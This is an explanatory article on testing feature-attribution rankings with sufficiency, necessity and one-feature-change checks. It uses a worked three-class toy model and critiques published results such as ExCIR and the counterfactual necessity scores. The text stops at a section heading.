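# Testing feature explanations with counterfactual sanity checks and multiple model outputs

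## What a feature ranking claims and what can be tested

Feature attribution methods explain what a machine-learning model does by scoring its inputs. The model takes a list of features, such as the pixels of a photograph, the words of a review or the sensor readings of a car, and returns a number, such as a price, a risk or a score for one class. A second procedure, the explainer, takes the model, and often one particular input, and returns a score for each feature. Sorting the features by score gives a feature ranking. A ranking for a loan application might put income first, late payments second and postcode near the bottom.

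A feature ranking may describe the model, but it may also reflect the explainer's settings or what the reader hoped to see. Testers usually check a ranking by keeping only the top-ranked features, or removing them, and seeing how the prediction changes. They can also change a feature and see whether the model responds as the ranking implies, or see how the explanation behaves when the model has several outputs. These tests are of little use until the tester knows what the ranking means, which depends on the explainer.

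### A model small enough to check by hand

Take a model with three features, x1, x2 and x3, that sorts inputs into three classes. For each class it computes a raw score, or logit:

A = 3x1 + 2x2

B = 3x1 + x3

C = 1.5

All three features equal 1 in the input being explained. The baseline, the value that replaces a feature when the tester treats it as absent, is 0. The logits are 5, 4 and 1.5.

Logits are not probabilities. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

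P(A) = exp(A) / (exp(A) + exp(B) + exp(C))

| Class | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 148.41 | 0.715 |
| B | 4 | 54.60 | 0.263 |
| C | 1.5 | 4.48 | 0.022 |

So the model predicts A with probability 0.715. Softmax keeps the classes in the same order and depends only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to all three doesn't change the probabilities. The probability of A depends on all three logits, even though logit A depends only on x1 and x2.

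An explanation of logit A gives x1 a score of 3, x2 a score of 2 and x3 a score of 0. Each score is the amount that feature adds to the logit, and the scores sum to 5. An explanation's target output is the number it explains, here logit A.

### How explainers produce their scores

*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines an explainer for one prediction as a function that takes a model f and an input x with d features and returns d numbers. The definition doesn't specify how to compute the numbers. Most explainers a reader will meet use one of four approaches.

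SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) uses a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. It starts with every feature absent, adds the features one at a time, and records how much the output changes with each addition. Each feature's score is its average change over all possible orders. For logit A the order makes no difference, because adding x1 always raises the logit by 3. If the logit were x1 times x2, the feature added second would account for the whole change of 1, so averaging would give each feature 0.5. With 20 features there are over a million subsets to evaluate, so practical versions use sampling or exploit the model's structure.

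SHAP also requires a definition of an "absent" feature. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes three common options. The explainer can replace the feature with a fixed baseline value, draw replacement values from a reference distribution while ignoring the features that are present, or average the model's output over inputs that share the present features' values. The third method keeps the combinations realistic but is harder to estimate. The second and third methods give the same scores when the features are independent, but the scores can differ when the features are correlated, as they are in most real data.

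LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) makes many altered copies of the input, records the model's output on each, and fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the scores. They describe the original model's behaviour in a neighbourhood of the input, and someone has to choose how wide that neighbourhood is and how to generate the copies.

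Permutation importance works on a whole dataset. It shuffles one feature's column, so that each row receives another row's value, and the feature's score is how much accuracy the model loses.

Gradient attribution uses the gradient of the target output with respect to each feature, which is the rate at which the output changes when the feature changes very slightly. For a neural network, a single backward pass computes the gradients for all the features. A common variant, gradient × input, multiplies each gradient by the feature's current value. Another, Integrated Gradients, averages each feature's gradient along a path from the baseline to the input, usually a straight line, and multiplies the average by the difference between the feature's input and baseline values.

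On logit A, SHAP, the plain gradient and gradient × input all return 3, 2 and 0, and LIME finds the same coefficients if its linear fit is unpenalised. This agreement depends on the logit being linear, the inputs all being 1 and the baseline being 0. If x1 is lowered to 0.5, its gradient is still 3, so the gradient ranks x1 first, but its gradient × input score falls to 1.5, which puts x2 first. Both rankings are correct, because the gradient measures the effect of a further small change and gradient × input measures the contribution of the present value. If the inputs stay at 1 and the baseline is moved to 1 instead, SHAP gives every feature a score of 0, because the input no longer differs from the baseline.

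Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions, and that a ranking needs to be reported with the choices behind it. If an explainer computes a ranking against the dataset average but a test replaces absent features with 0, the ranking can fail the test, and the mismatch may be the cause.

### Local and global, signed and unsigned

A local ranking concerns one prediction, while a global ranking concerns the model's behaviour over a dataset. SHAP, LIME and gradients give local scores, though people often average these over many inputs to get a global ranking. Permutation importance is already global. Local and global rankings can disagree without either being wrong. If x1 equals 1 in every row of a dataset, shuffling its column changes nothing, so its permutation importance is 0, even though its local score for logit A is 3 on every row. This happens because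 permutation importance depends on how much a feature varies in the data as well as on how the model uses it.

Scores may also have a sign, which is positive if the feature pushed the target output up and negative if it pushed the output down. If we add a term of −4x3 to logit A, x3 receives a score of −4. It then ranks last when features are sorted by signed score, but first when they are sorted by absolute value. Some explainers discard the sign. Wang and colleagues describe an early method for images that takes, for each pixel, the largest absolute gradient among the red, green and blue channels. They also note that two other methods, deconvolutional networks and guided backpropagation, cannot identify negative influence. Permutation importance lacks this kind of sign too, because it measures lost accuracy. An unsigned ranking can support the prediction that changing x3 will move the output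 a lot, but not a prediction about the direction.

### Why there is usually no answer key

For most models, we can't test an explainer by comparing its scores with the correct ones, because no correct ones are available. Wang and colleagues explain that there are d unknown scores and only one prediction for them to account for, so infinitely many sets of scores fit. For logit A, if the scores only have to sum to the difference between the prediction and the baseline, a property called completeness, then 3, 2 and 0 would work, but so would 2, 2 and 1, or 0, 0 and 5.

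The standard remedy is to add rules that the scores must satisfy. One rule is that a feature the model ignores must score 0. This rules out any credit for x3 but still allows scores of 4, 1 and 0. Another rule, linearity, is that if a model is a weighted sum of simpler models, its scores must be the same weighted sum of theirs. Logit A is 3 times a model that returns x1 plus 2 times a model that returns x2, so its scores must be 3, 2 and 0.

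In most real models, features interact, and the scores then depend on the baseline and on the meaning of absence, which the rules do not specify. Sarpong and Commey cite a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that no attribution method can satisfy all of a small set of reasonable requirements. They also cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the typical rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). Two conflicting rankings cannot both be the right answer to the same question, but they may well be answers to different questions.

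Researchers can avoid this problem by building a model whose workings they know, as in the three-feature example. Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, cites experiments by Guidotti in which explainers missed relevant features or gave them the wrong weights despite scoring high on fidelity (how closely the explainer's simplified model matches the original's predictions). He also says there are too few benchmark datasets with annotations of the expected explanation. More of them would help, but annotators mark what a person would use to reach the answer, and the model may have used something else.

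### Faithful and plausible are different things

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its output. Their example is a system with an extra component that learns from human-written justifications to write one for each decision. These justifications will tend to sound right, but nothing ensures that they reflect what the model did.

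A faithful explanation can also look wrong. Wang and colleagues recall a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. A faithful explanation of that classifier highlights the snow, which looks like a mistake in the explanation to a casual reader. An explanation that highlighted the ears and muzzle would look fine but hide the classifier's fault. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when explanations have legal consequences.

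Asking people which explanation they like therefore measures the wrong thing for this purpose. Stefanowski reports a survey from Zofia Frąckowiak's master's thesis, in which 148 respondents chose among animal photographs highlighted by three explainers. One explainer scored 1,045 points, against 763 and 643 for the other two. But the choices also tracked the features that respondents had said they expected to matter, such as an elephant's trunk or a tiger's stripes. This finding is useful for designing explanations for people to read, but it isn't evidence that the network used those features.

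Faithfulness is harder to assess because nobody can directly observe a model's decision process and compare the explanation with it. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), every assessment relies on a proxy, the proxies rest on different assumptions, and their results can vary across tasks and models. A tester has to derive an observable consequence from the explanation and check it.

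### Four questions a tester can ask

A tester who can run the model on inputs of their own choosing can ask four questions about a ranking.

1. Are the top features enough? Keep them, replace the rest with baseline values or retrain the model without them, and see whether the prediction or the accuracy survives. This is a sufficiency test.
2. Are the top features needed? Remove or change them and see whether the prediction or the accuracy is lost. This is a necessity test.
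3. Does the model respond to changes as the ranking implies? Change a feature by a realistic amount and compare the response with the score.
4. Does the explanation follow the output it is about? Ask for an explanation of a different class, or of a different number computed from the same logits, and see whether the scores change as they should.

A good ranking can pass some of these tests and fail others. *A unified framework for evaluating the robustness of machine-learning interpretability* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that a feature should be necessary and sufficient in proportion to its importance, then finds cases where the order given by LIME or SHAP matches neither necessity nor sufficiency. A feature can be sufficient without being necessary, for instance when another feature carries the same information.

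A counterfactual test of a feature ranking differs from a counterfactual explanation. Stefanowski describes a counterfactual explanation as the smallest change to an input that would produce a different prediction. For example, a loan applicant learns that the answer would have been yes with a slightly higher income. The changed input is the explanation in that case, whereas in a test of a ranking the explanation already exists and the changed input is used to check it. The test only shows how the model behaves. Raising the tyre pressure in a row of data shows how the model responds to tyre pressure, but whether a real car would become safer is a separate causal question.

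The claim "x1 matters most" is incomplete unless it names the output, in this case logit A. The scores 3, 2 and 0 do not explain why the model chose A over B, because that choice depends on the gap of 1 between the two logits.

### Where the set of tests comes from

These questions appear together in *Explainability of Complex AI Models with Correlation Impact Ratio* (Sengupta, Khadka and colleagues, 2026), which proposes ExCIR, a global score meant to capture how closely a feature moves with a model's output. The paper's supplement stress-tests ExCIR, SHAP and LIME, mostly on synthetic data from 20 vehicle sensors. The tests include sufficiency and necessity, stability under noise and drift, correlated features, running time, multi-output behaviour, uncertainty, and "counterfactual sanity checks".

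The term "counterfactual sanity check" has no standard definition, and Sengupta and colleagues do not define it formally. They make small changes to one feature at a time (speed, brake pressure, tyre pressure) and plot the average predicted risk to see whether it changes as domain knowledge suggests. Similar names elsewhere refer to different procedures. The "sanity tests" in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) check whether an explainer ranks features that are irrelevant to a prediction above relevant ones. The "self-consistency check" in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) has a language model rewrite a résumé so that its own hiring recommendation would flip, then submits the new résumé in a fresh session to see whether it does. Other researchers use "sanity check" to mean scrambling the model or the data and seeing whether the explanation changes.

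Comparing the model's response with domain knowledge is worthwhile, but it tests the model more than the explanation. If predicted risk rises with speed, as any driver would expect, the model passes even if the explainer ranked speed last. A test of the ranking has to derive the expected response from the ranking itself. The tester chooses a realistic change to a feature, predicts from the feature's score how the target output should respond, and then compares that prediction with the model's actual output.

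## Test whether the top features are enough and whether they are needed

The most direct way to test a feature ranking is to remove features. A sufficiency test removes all but the top features, while a necessity test removes only the top ones. Both tests are easy to run but harder to interpret, because the result depends on what replaces the removed features and which output the tester records.

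### Keep or remove features in a fixed model

In the simplest version, the tester leaves the trained model as it is.

1. Compute the ranking for one input and choose a baseline value for each feature, preferably the one the explainer used.
2. For the sufficiency test, keep the top k features, set every other feature to its baseline, and run the model.
3. For the necessity test, set the top m features to their baselines, keep the others, and run the model.
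4. Record whether the predicted class changed, or how far its logit or probability moved.
5. Repeat over many inputs and several values of k and m, then do the same with randomly chosen features.

Random features serve as a baseline because some models keep their prediction whatever the tester removes, while others lose it at the slightest change. The test therefore supports a ranking only if its top features do better than random ones on the same model.

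The three-feature model is small enough to run every case. Its ranking for logit A is x1, x2, x3.

| Features kept | Features set to 0 | Logit A | Logit B | Logit C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x2, x3 | none | 5 | 4 | 1.5 | A |
| x2, x3 | x1 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | A |
| x1, x3 | x2 | 3 | 4 | 1.5 | B |
| x1, x2 | x3 | 5 | 3 | 1.5 | A |
| x1 | x2, x3 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 | A and B tie |
| x2 | x1, x3 | 2 | 0 | 1.5 | A |
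| x3 | x1, x2 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | C |

The top-ranked feature, x1, fails both tests, because removing it leaves A on top and keeping it alone produces a tie between A and B. The second-ranked feature, x2, passes both, since removing it makes B win and keeping it alone still gives A.

The ranking is nevertheless correct. It is a ranking for logit A, and x1 adds 3 to that logit while x2 adds only 2. But x1 also adds 3 to logit B, so it does nothing to separate A from B, and the tests above recorded which class won. A tester who records logit A instead will see it fall by 3 without x1 and by 2 without x2, as the ranking implies. (The probability of A behaves like the winning class here, and falls further without x2.)

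The top two features, {x1, x2}, pass both tests as a pair. The model outputs A when only these features are kept and C when they are removed. A ranking with x2 first and x1 second would get the same result, because the test at k = 2 selects the same two features either way. Passing also doesn't show that both features are needed for the choice of A, since x2 passes both tests on its own.

### Graded scores and curves

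Recording only the winner throws away information. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, use a graded score for text classifiers. Let ŷ be the class the model predicts for input x, let f(x)ŷ be the probability it gives that class, and let e mark the words to keep. Then:

Sufficiency = f(x)ŷ − f(Replace(x, e))ŷ

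Replace(x, e) is the input with every unmarked word replaced by something uninformative. A lower sufficiency score is better, because it means the model stays confident with only the marked words. The necessity score, called comprehensiveness, is the same difference after removing the explanation's highest-ranked words, and a higher score is better. So that neither score depends on a single k, sufficiency is averaged over inputs that keep 5, 10, 20 and 50% of the words, and comprehensiveness over inputs that keep 95, 90, 80 and 50%.

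In the three-feature model, keeping only the pair {x1, x2} raises the probability of A from 0.715 to 0.858, so the pair's sufficiency score is −0.143. A negative score is valid and means that the discarded feature lowered the probability of the predicted class, as x3 did by supporting B. Removing the pair instead lowers the probability of A from 0.715 to 0.122, which gives a comprehensiveness score of 0.593.

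Deletion and insertion curves test every cut-off. For a deletion curve, the tester starts from the full input, sets features to their baselines one at a time from the top of the ranking, and plots the output after each step. A good ranking makes the output fall early, which leaves a small area under the curve. An insertion curve starts from the baseline input and restores features in the same order, so a good ranking makes the output rise early and gives a large area. Some researchers instead report the area over the deletion curve, known as the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), for which larger is better.

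Curves can detect differences in feature order that a single test at k = 2 misses. Deleting x1, then x2, then x3 takes logit A through 5, 2, 0 and 0, with an area of 4.5 if each step has width 1. Deleting x2 first gives 5, 3, 0 and 0, with an area of 5.5. A smaller area is better in a deletion test, so the correct order scores better, provided that the tester plots the logit the ranking was about.

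Sengupta and colleagues caution that the areas depend on the baseline, the number of steps and the number of top features tested, so a method can do better or worse on them even when its scores carry the same information about the output.

### The off-distribution objection

A review with 95% of its words blanked out is very different from a normal review. If the model's training data included no such inputs, its output may have little to do with the words the tester removed. Researchers call these inputs out-of-distribution, and many have raised this problem.

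Hase and colleagues credit Hooker and colleagues with the most concrete version of the argument, which is that when performance falls after features are removed, it is hard to know whether the cause is the lost information or the unfamiliar input. Hase and colleagues don't find this quite enough, because for one trained model the cause is clear: the tester replaced some features and the prediction changed. They reply that asking what would have happened if the altered input had been familiar means asking about a different model, trained on different data.

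Their own argument is about what people take an explanation to mean. They suggest that a reader who is told a word was important expects to learn how training on data led the model to treat that word as evidence. On unfamiliar inputs, though, the output also depends on things the data didn't determine, such as the random starting weights and the designer's choice of settings. The explanation then conveys something other than what the reader expects. They call this mismatch social misalignment, a term they take from Jacovi and Goldberg.

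In their example, they train BERT, a language model, to judge the sentiment of single words, then test an explanation by replacing the word with BERT's special mask token. Every altered input is then a lone mask token, an input that never appeared in the training data. The model still returns a probability for it, and every importance score depends on that probability, even though nothing in the data determined it.

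This doesn't matter to a tester who only needs to know how a deployed system will respond to blanked-out fields, because the test measures that response directly. But it is a problem for anyone who wants to know what the model learned, since the same explanation could score differently on two models trained on the same data from different random starts.

Researchers have proposed several remedies, including choosing replacements that look less strange. For text, Hase and colleagues compared deleting the words, substituting a zero vector or a special token, averaging the prediction over plausible substitute words, and blocking the model's attention to the words. Some of these methods produced less unfamiliar inputs than others, but none helped as much as changing how the model was trained.

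That remedy, which they call counterfactual training, adds an altered copy of every input, with the same label, to each training batch. The copy keeps 5, 10, 20 or 50% of the words, chosen at random because running a real explainer on every training example would take too much computation. Across six text datasets, the method lowered test accuracy by 0.7 points on average, made the models much more robust to missing words, and changed the explanation scores drastically. Hase and colleagues don't claim that it removes all influence of the random seed. It also has to happen during training, so an auditor who can't alter the finished model can't use it.

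Another proposal, EVAL-X, trains a separate model on inputs with missing features and uses it to score explanations. This addresses the problem of strange inputs, but Hase and colleagues object that the scores may then describe the evaluation model rather than the one that made the decisions.

None of these remedies stops people from optimising for the test. Hase and colleagues also compared explainers with random search, which tries random sets of words and keeps the set that scores best. With equal computing budgets, only their own search procedure consistently beat random search; LIME and Integrated Gradients were among the methods that did not. Their procedure outscored the next best method by up to 5.4 points on sufficiency and 17 on comprehensiveness. But because it searches directly for high scores, its success on the same test is weak evidence that it has found what the model relies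 on.

### What retraining changes

Hooker and colleagues proposed a different solution, ROAR (remove and retrain). The tester trains a new model without the removed features, instead of giving an already trained model inputs that lack them.

1. Rank the features for the original model, over the whole dataset.
2. For sufficiency, discard every feature except the top k from the training and test data. For necessity, discard the top m.
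3. Train a new model with the same architecture and settings.
4. Compare its test accuracy with the accuracy obtained from other rankings at the same k or m.

The inputs are no longer strange because the new model trained on similar ones, but the tester is now examining a different model. Retraining measures how much useful information the features contain rather than how much the original model used them.

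The difference appears if we add a fourth feature, x4, that equals x1 in every row but that the original model ignores. Setting x1 to 0 in the original model lowers logit A by 3. A model retrained without x1 can use x4 instead and lose nothing, so x1 appears unnecessary even though the original model depended on it. Retraining also makes the sufficiency test overrate x4, which preserves as much accuracy as x1 even though a ranking that put x4 first would be wrong about the original model.

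Retraining is the right test for choosing which sensors to install, because that choice depends on what a future model could do with the data. It gives only indirect evidence about why an existing model made its predictions. Hase and colleagues add that ROAR evaluates large sets of explanations at once, so it can't show whether the explanation of a single prediction is good.

### ExCIR's keep and remove results

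Sengupta and colleagues used retraining to compare ExCIR, their global dependence score, with SHAP. For one dataset, they retrained the same neural network on the top features from each method. This dataset has 1,186 EEG recordings from people with normal cognition, mild cognitive impairment or dementia, and 23 features computed from the signals and the person's age.

| Features kept | ExCIR accuracy | SHAP accuracy |
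|---|---|---|
| Top 6 | 62.7% | 56.2% |
| Top 8 | 65.1% | 56.2% |

Always guessing the most common class would be correct about 39% of the time, so both sets of features are informative, and ExCIR's are more so. The figures have no confidence intervals, so it's hard to say how much of the gap would remain after another training run. Because this is a retraining test, it supports ExCIR as a way of choosing features but doesn't show that the original network relied on ExCIR's choices more than on SHAP's.

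The results on the synthetic vehicle data, with 20 sensors, are harder to make sense of. In the main text, Sengupta and colleagues claim that ExCIR beats SHAP and LIME at k = 6 and that the three converge at k = 8. The table they cite gives running times, overall accuracies and a check on computing budgets, but no accuracies by k. One passage of the supplement repeats the claim, but two others contradict it. In both, SHAP and LIME do slightly better when k is very small, and ExCIR catches up at about k = 8 in one and k = 10 in the other.

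The removal results conflict as well. In one part of the supplement, removing SHAP's top features causes the steepest loss of accuracy, while in another, removing ExCIR's does. The shape of the curves is more informative than which one falls fastest. Accuracy drops clearly only after the tester has removed about 15 of the 20 features. Sengupta and colleagues conclude that the highly ranked features are "truly necessary", but a retrained model loses little accuracy without most of them, which suggests that they are mostly unnecessary. The remaining sensors evidently hold much of the same information.

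The significance tests have a further problem. Sengupta and colleagues compare ExCIR with SHAP under protocol A, and with permutation importance under protocol B, as a stand-in for SHAP that needs less computation. They state that positive differences favour ExCIR, after reversing the sign for measures where lower is better.

| Measure | Protocol A | Protocol B |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | −0.054, significant | −0.018, not significant |
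| Deletion area | −0.049, significant | 0.001, not significant |
| Running time | +0.216, significant | +0.645, significant |

By that rule, ExCIR does significantly worse than SHAP on sufficiency and deletion under protocol A, but the text describes the same results as significant advantages for ExCIR. The running-time row suggests that the minus signs are not a slip, since ExCIR is faster and its difference is positive, as the rule requires. The effect sizes are also consistent with SHAP doing better, because ExCIR tends towards lower sufficiency and larger deletion areas.

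In another table, however, ExCIR has a sufficiency of 0.71, compared with 0.60 for SHAP and 0.57 for LIME, and the smallest deletion area of the three. Those figures come from the version of the experiment with fewer rows of data, whereas the significance tests used the full model. That difference is a weak explanation for the reversal, because Sengupta and colleagues also report that ExCIR ranks the features identically in both. The vehicle data therefore don't establish that ExCIR's top features are more sufficient or more necessary than SHAP's. Sengupta and colleagues treat sufficiency and deletion as secondary, and base their case for ExCIR on speed and on a measure of shared information between features and predictions. ExCIR's lead on that measure is less independent as evidence than it seems, because they also prove that ExCIR's score rises with shared information under certain assumptions.

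### Search for a counterexample instead of using a baseline

A baseline tests one replacement value per feature. In *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) use a search algorithm to choose the values. They use two programs that generate counterfactual explanations (counterfactuals). One follows a method from Wachter and colleagues, and the other, DiCE, also rewards variety among the changes it finds.

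For necessity, they allow the search to change only the feature under test. For sufficiency, they hold that feature fixed and allow everything else to change. If N is the number of inputs and nCF is the number of counterfactuals requested for each, the scores are:

Necessity = (counterfactuals found by changing only the feature) / (nCF × N)

Sufficiency = (counterfactuals found by changing anything) / (nCF × N) − (counterfactuals found with the feature fixed) / (nCF × N)

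A counterfactual counts only if it is distinct and changes the prediction. Suppose a tester requests 800 counterfactuals, 4 for each of 200 inputs. If changing income alone produces 240, income's necessity is 240/800 = 0.30. If an unrestricted search finds all 800 and a search with income fixed finds 760, income's sufficiency is 1.00 − 0.95 = 0.05. Subtracting from the unrestricted rate avoids attributing to income any failures that would happen even if every feature could change.

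This is a much harder sufficiency test than setting the other features to a baseline. The search looks for values that overturn the prediction, and one success counts against the feature, so the range of values it may use has a large effect. In the three-feature model, when x2 is fixed at 1 and x1 and x3 vary between 0 and 1, logit A is at least 2, which is higher than logit C. It also exceeds logit B by 2 − x3, which is at least 1. No counterfactual exists, so x2 has a sufficiency of 1. If x3 may go as high as 3, the model can predict B. The search can then find as many counterfactuals as the tester requests, and the sufficiency of x2 drops to 0, even though the model and the ranking are the same.

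The definitions also assume that the features are independent, so that any of them can change while the rest stay fixed. When features are correlated, the search can produce combinations that never occur, and the off-distribution objection applies again.

Mothilal and colleagues use a small example to show why features with little weight can still be necessary. A model outputs yes when 0.45x1 + 0.1x2 is at least 0.5, and both features equal 1, for a total of 0.55. LIME and SHAP rank x1 far above x2. But the total is so close to the threshold that lowering either feature alone can change the output to no. Lowering x2 to 0.49 is enough, as is lowering x1 to 0.88.

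### Results on income and credit data

Mothilal and colleagues ran both tests on the standard datasets Adult-Income and LendingClub, which have 8 features each, and German-Credit, which has 20. For 200 random test inputs per dataset, they separately tested the features that LIME and SHAP ranked first, second and third, requesting between 1 and 8 counterfactuals. For comparison, they let the search change all the features outside the top three.

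On German-Credit, no top-three feature had a necessity above 50%, and many were below 30%, while the other seventeen features together reached almost 100%. Adult-Income showed a similar but weaker pattern. Mothilal and colleagues acknowledge that comparing one feature with many probably contributes to the gap. Higher-ranked features were still generally more necessary than lower-ranked ones, except for the feature LIME ranked second on Adult-Income, which was usually education.

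Sufficiency was close to zero on both datasets. With any one of the top three features fixed, the search still found nearly all the requested counterfactuals. Fixing the top features together gave similarly low scores.

LendingClub was different because one feature, the loan's grade, dominates it. The lender assigns the grade on a seven-level scale, based on credit score and other factors. LIME ranked grade first for 98% of the inputs and SHAP for 73%. When the tester requested one counterfactual, changing only LIME's top feature almost always changed the model's output. Necessity fell as the tester requested more counterfactuals, and with DiCE, the features outside the top three had higher necessity than grade once the tester requested more than four. Sufficiency measured with DiCE stayed below 20% even for LendingClub.

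Part of that fall in necessity comes from how the score is calculated. A feature with seven levels has six other values, so changing it alone can produce at most six distinct counterfactuals. When eight are requested, its necessity can't exceed 0.75, even if every alternative changes the prediction. The maximum for a yes-or-no feature is 0.125. The results for one counterfactual are therefore easier to interpret than those for eight, at least for features with few values.

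The search method can also distort sufficiency. On LendingClub, the Wachter method gave higher sufficiency than DiCE when the tester requested several counterfactuals. Mothilal and colleagues explain that the Wachter method has difficulty finding several distinct counterfactuals because it has no mechanism for encouraging variety. When a search fails, the fixed feature looks more sufficient than it is.

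They conclude that highly ranked features are often neither necessary nor sufficient. That is right under these definitions, and it should worry anyone who tells a rejected applicant that changing the top-ranked feature would reverse the decision. It is much weaker evidence that LIME and SHAP misdescribed the models. If a model's decision depends a little on each of 20 features, a search can hold any one of them fixed and still reverse the decision by changing the other 19, so even an accurate ranking would fail the sufficiency test.

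### A different definition of sufficiency

Results from oil and gas exploration show how much the definition matters. Chowdhury, Mustafa and colleagues (2025), in *A unified framework for evaluating robustness of Machine Learning Interpretability*, studied classifiers that predict whether a drilling prospect contains hydrocarbons. Their data come from a database of more than 200 drilled prospects, each with 35 attributes.

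Their necessity score resembles that of Mothilal and colleagues, but without the search. They vary one feature over a range of values, hold the rest constant, and count how often the prediction changes. To measure sufficiency, they copy a reference prospect's value for one feature into prospects that the model put in the other class, and count how often the model then gives them the reference prospect's class. A feature scores well on this measure if its value can bring about a prediction, whereas in the version by Mothilal and colleagues it scores well if its value can keep a prediction the same however the other features change.

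Chowdhury and colleagues scored each rank by averaging the global scores of the features that appeared at that rank across the test cases. They did this for LIME and SHAP on four models: logistic regression, naive Bayes, a random forest, and a voting classifier that combines the other three.

For naive Bayes and the voting classifier, the second-ranked features under both explainers were more necessary than the first-ranked ones, which contradicts the hypothesis that necessity follows importance. These two results are hardly independent, since naive Bayes has five of the voting classifier's seven votes. SHAP's feature ranking matched the sufficiency scores for all four models.

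SHAP's top features had almost no sufficiency on Adult-Income and German-Credit, while on the drilling data its ranking followed sufficiency closely. The datasets and models differ, and so does the question. Chowdhury and colleagues checked whether sufficiency declines with rank, which can happen even if every score is low, and their definition of sufficiency doesn't require that a search for counterexamples fail. The drilling data are proprietary, so outside researchers can't apply the stricter definition to the same prospects to check whether SHAP's ranking still follows sufficiency.

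## Change one feature and compare the response with the ranking

Sufficiency and necessity tests set features to a baseline, which often produces inputs that could never occur. A counterfactual sanity check uses smaller, more realistic changes, such as adding 10 km/h to a car's speed. The check requires no retraining and works on any model the tester can run. Deciding what a ranking implies is difficult, because a score of 3 for speed usually doesn't predict how the model's output will change when the speed goes up.

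### How to run the check

1. Choose the target output, which should be the one the explainer used.
2. Choose a step for each feature that is realistic for the data, such as half of the feature's standard deviation.
3. Add the step to that feature in every row, leave the other features alone, and run the model on the old and new rows.
4. Average the change in the output over the rows.
5. Repeat with several steps, up and down, and plot the average change against the step.
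6. Do the same for features from the middle and the bottom of the ranking.

If f is the model and n the number of rows, the average response to raising feature j by a step s is:

R_j(s) = (1/n) × Σ [ f(row i with feature j raised by s) − f(row i) ]

For a local ranking, the sum has only one row, the input being explained. Mothilal and colleagues also changed one feature at a time when they computed necessity scores from counterfactuals, but they counted reversed predictions instead of measuring how far the output moved.

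The response curve is closely related to the partial dependence plot, which shows the average output when every row has the same value v for the feature:

PD_j(v) = (1/n) × Σ f(row i with feature j set to v)

To find the partial dependence at 80 km/h, the tester sets every car's speed to 80, whether it was doing 30 or 110, and averages the model's predictions. For a response curve, the tester adds the same amount to each car's own speed, so the cars stay closer to their original values. An individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot shows a separate line for each car instead of the average.

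Separate lines are useful when responses cancel out. Suppose raising a feature increases the output by 0.2 in half the rows and lowers it by 0.2 in the other half. The average response is 0, the same as for a feature the model ignores. A tester comparing the sizes of responses should therefore average the absolute changes, and use the signed average only for questions about direction.

A very small step can also make an important feature look unimportant. Many models for tabular data are built from decision trees, and a tree's output changes only when a feature crosses a learned threshold. A very small step may cross no threshold in most rows, so the response looks like zero even if the model relies heavily on the feature.

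### What a ranking predicts

The tester can check whether the output moves in the right direction, whether it moves more for higher-ranked features, and whether features with no effect rank near the bottom.

Predicting the direction of the change requires signed scores, and the right prediction depends on the explainer. A positive gradient means that a small increase in the feature will raise the output, whereas a positive SHAP score means that the feature's present value raised the output compared with the baseline. If a car has underinflated tyres, SHAP may give tyre pressure a positive score for risk because the low pressure raised the predicted risk above average, but pumping up the tyres should lower the risk. The sensible prediction from a positive SHAP score is that moving the feature towards its baseline will lower the output.

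The tester sorts the features by how much changing each one moves the output, then computes the rank correlation between this order and the explainer's. If no realistic change to a feature moves the output in any row, that feature should rank near the bottom, although a feature that acts only in combination with others can seem to have no effect when changed alone.

With an unsigned score, such as permutation importance, a tester can check only the order and where the score puts features without an effect.

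### Step size and units can reverse the order

In the three-feature model, the scores for logit A are 3 for x1, 2 for x2 and 0 for x3. The table shows how logit A and the probability of A change when each feature falls from 1.

| Feature lowered | Logit A, step of 1 | Probability, step of 1 | Probability, step of 0.5 | Probability, step of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | −3 | −0.209 | −0.050 | −0.005 |
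| x2 | −2 | −0.462 | −0.235 | −0.042 |
| x3 | 0 | +0.143 | +0.083 | +0.018 |

Logit A responds exactly as the scores imply, but the probability doesn't because it also depends on the other two logits. Changing x3 clearly affects the probability, even though x3 has a score of 0. A tester who computed scores for the logit but recorded the probability would mistakenly conclude that the explainer had ranked the features in the wrong order and that x3 didn't belong at the bottom.

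The order of the responses also depends on the step size. Lowering x1 by 1 changes the probability more than lowering x3 by 1, but at steps of 0.5 or 0.1, x3 has the larger effect. This happens because x1 supports A and B equally, so lowering it helps only C, which starts with almost no probability. C's probability becomes substantial only after x1 has lost most of its value. Changing only the step size from 1 to 0.1 changes the rank correlation between the scores and the responses from 0.5 to −0.5.

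With real features, the result also depends on units. If the tester raises every feature by one unit, tyre pressure will look important in a dataset that records bars and irrelevant in one that records kilopascals, because one bar is a large part of a car tyre's normal pressure and one kilopascal is a hundredth of a bar. Changing each feature by one standard deviation removes the dependence on units, but the tester must then assume that one standard deviation of speed is comparable to one standard deviation of tyre pressure.

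It is best to change the feature in a way that matches how the explainer produced its scores. Gradients describe small changes of equal size, so the tester should use small, equal steps in the units the model receives. SHAP compares the feature's current value with a baseline, so changing the value to that baseline is the closest match. Permutation importance swaps values between rows, so the matching change is to give each row another row's value.

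### The speed and brake case

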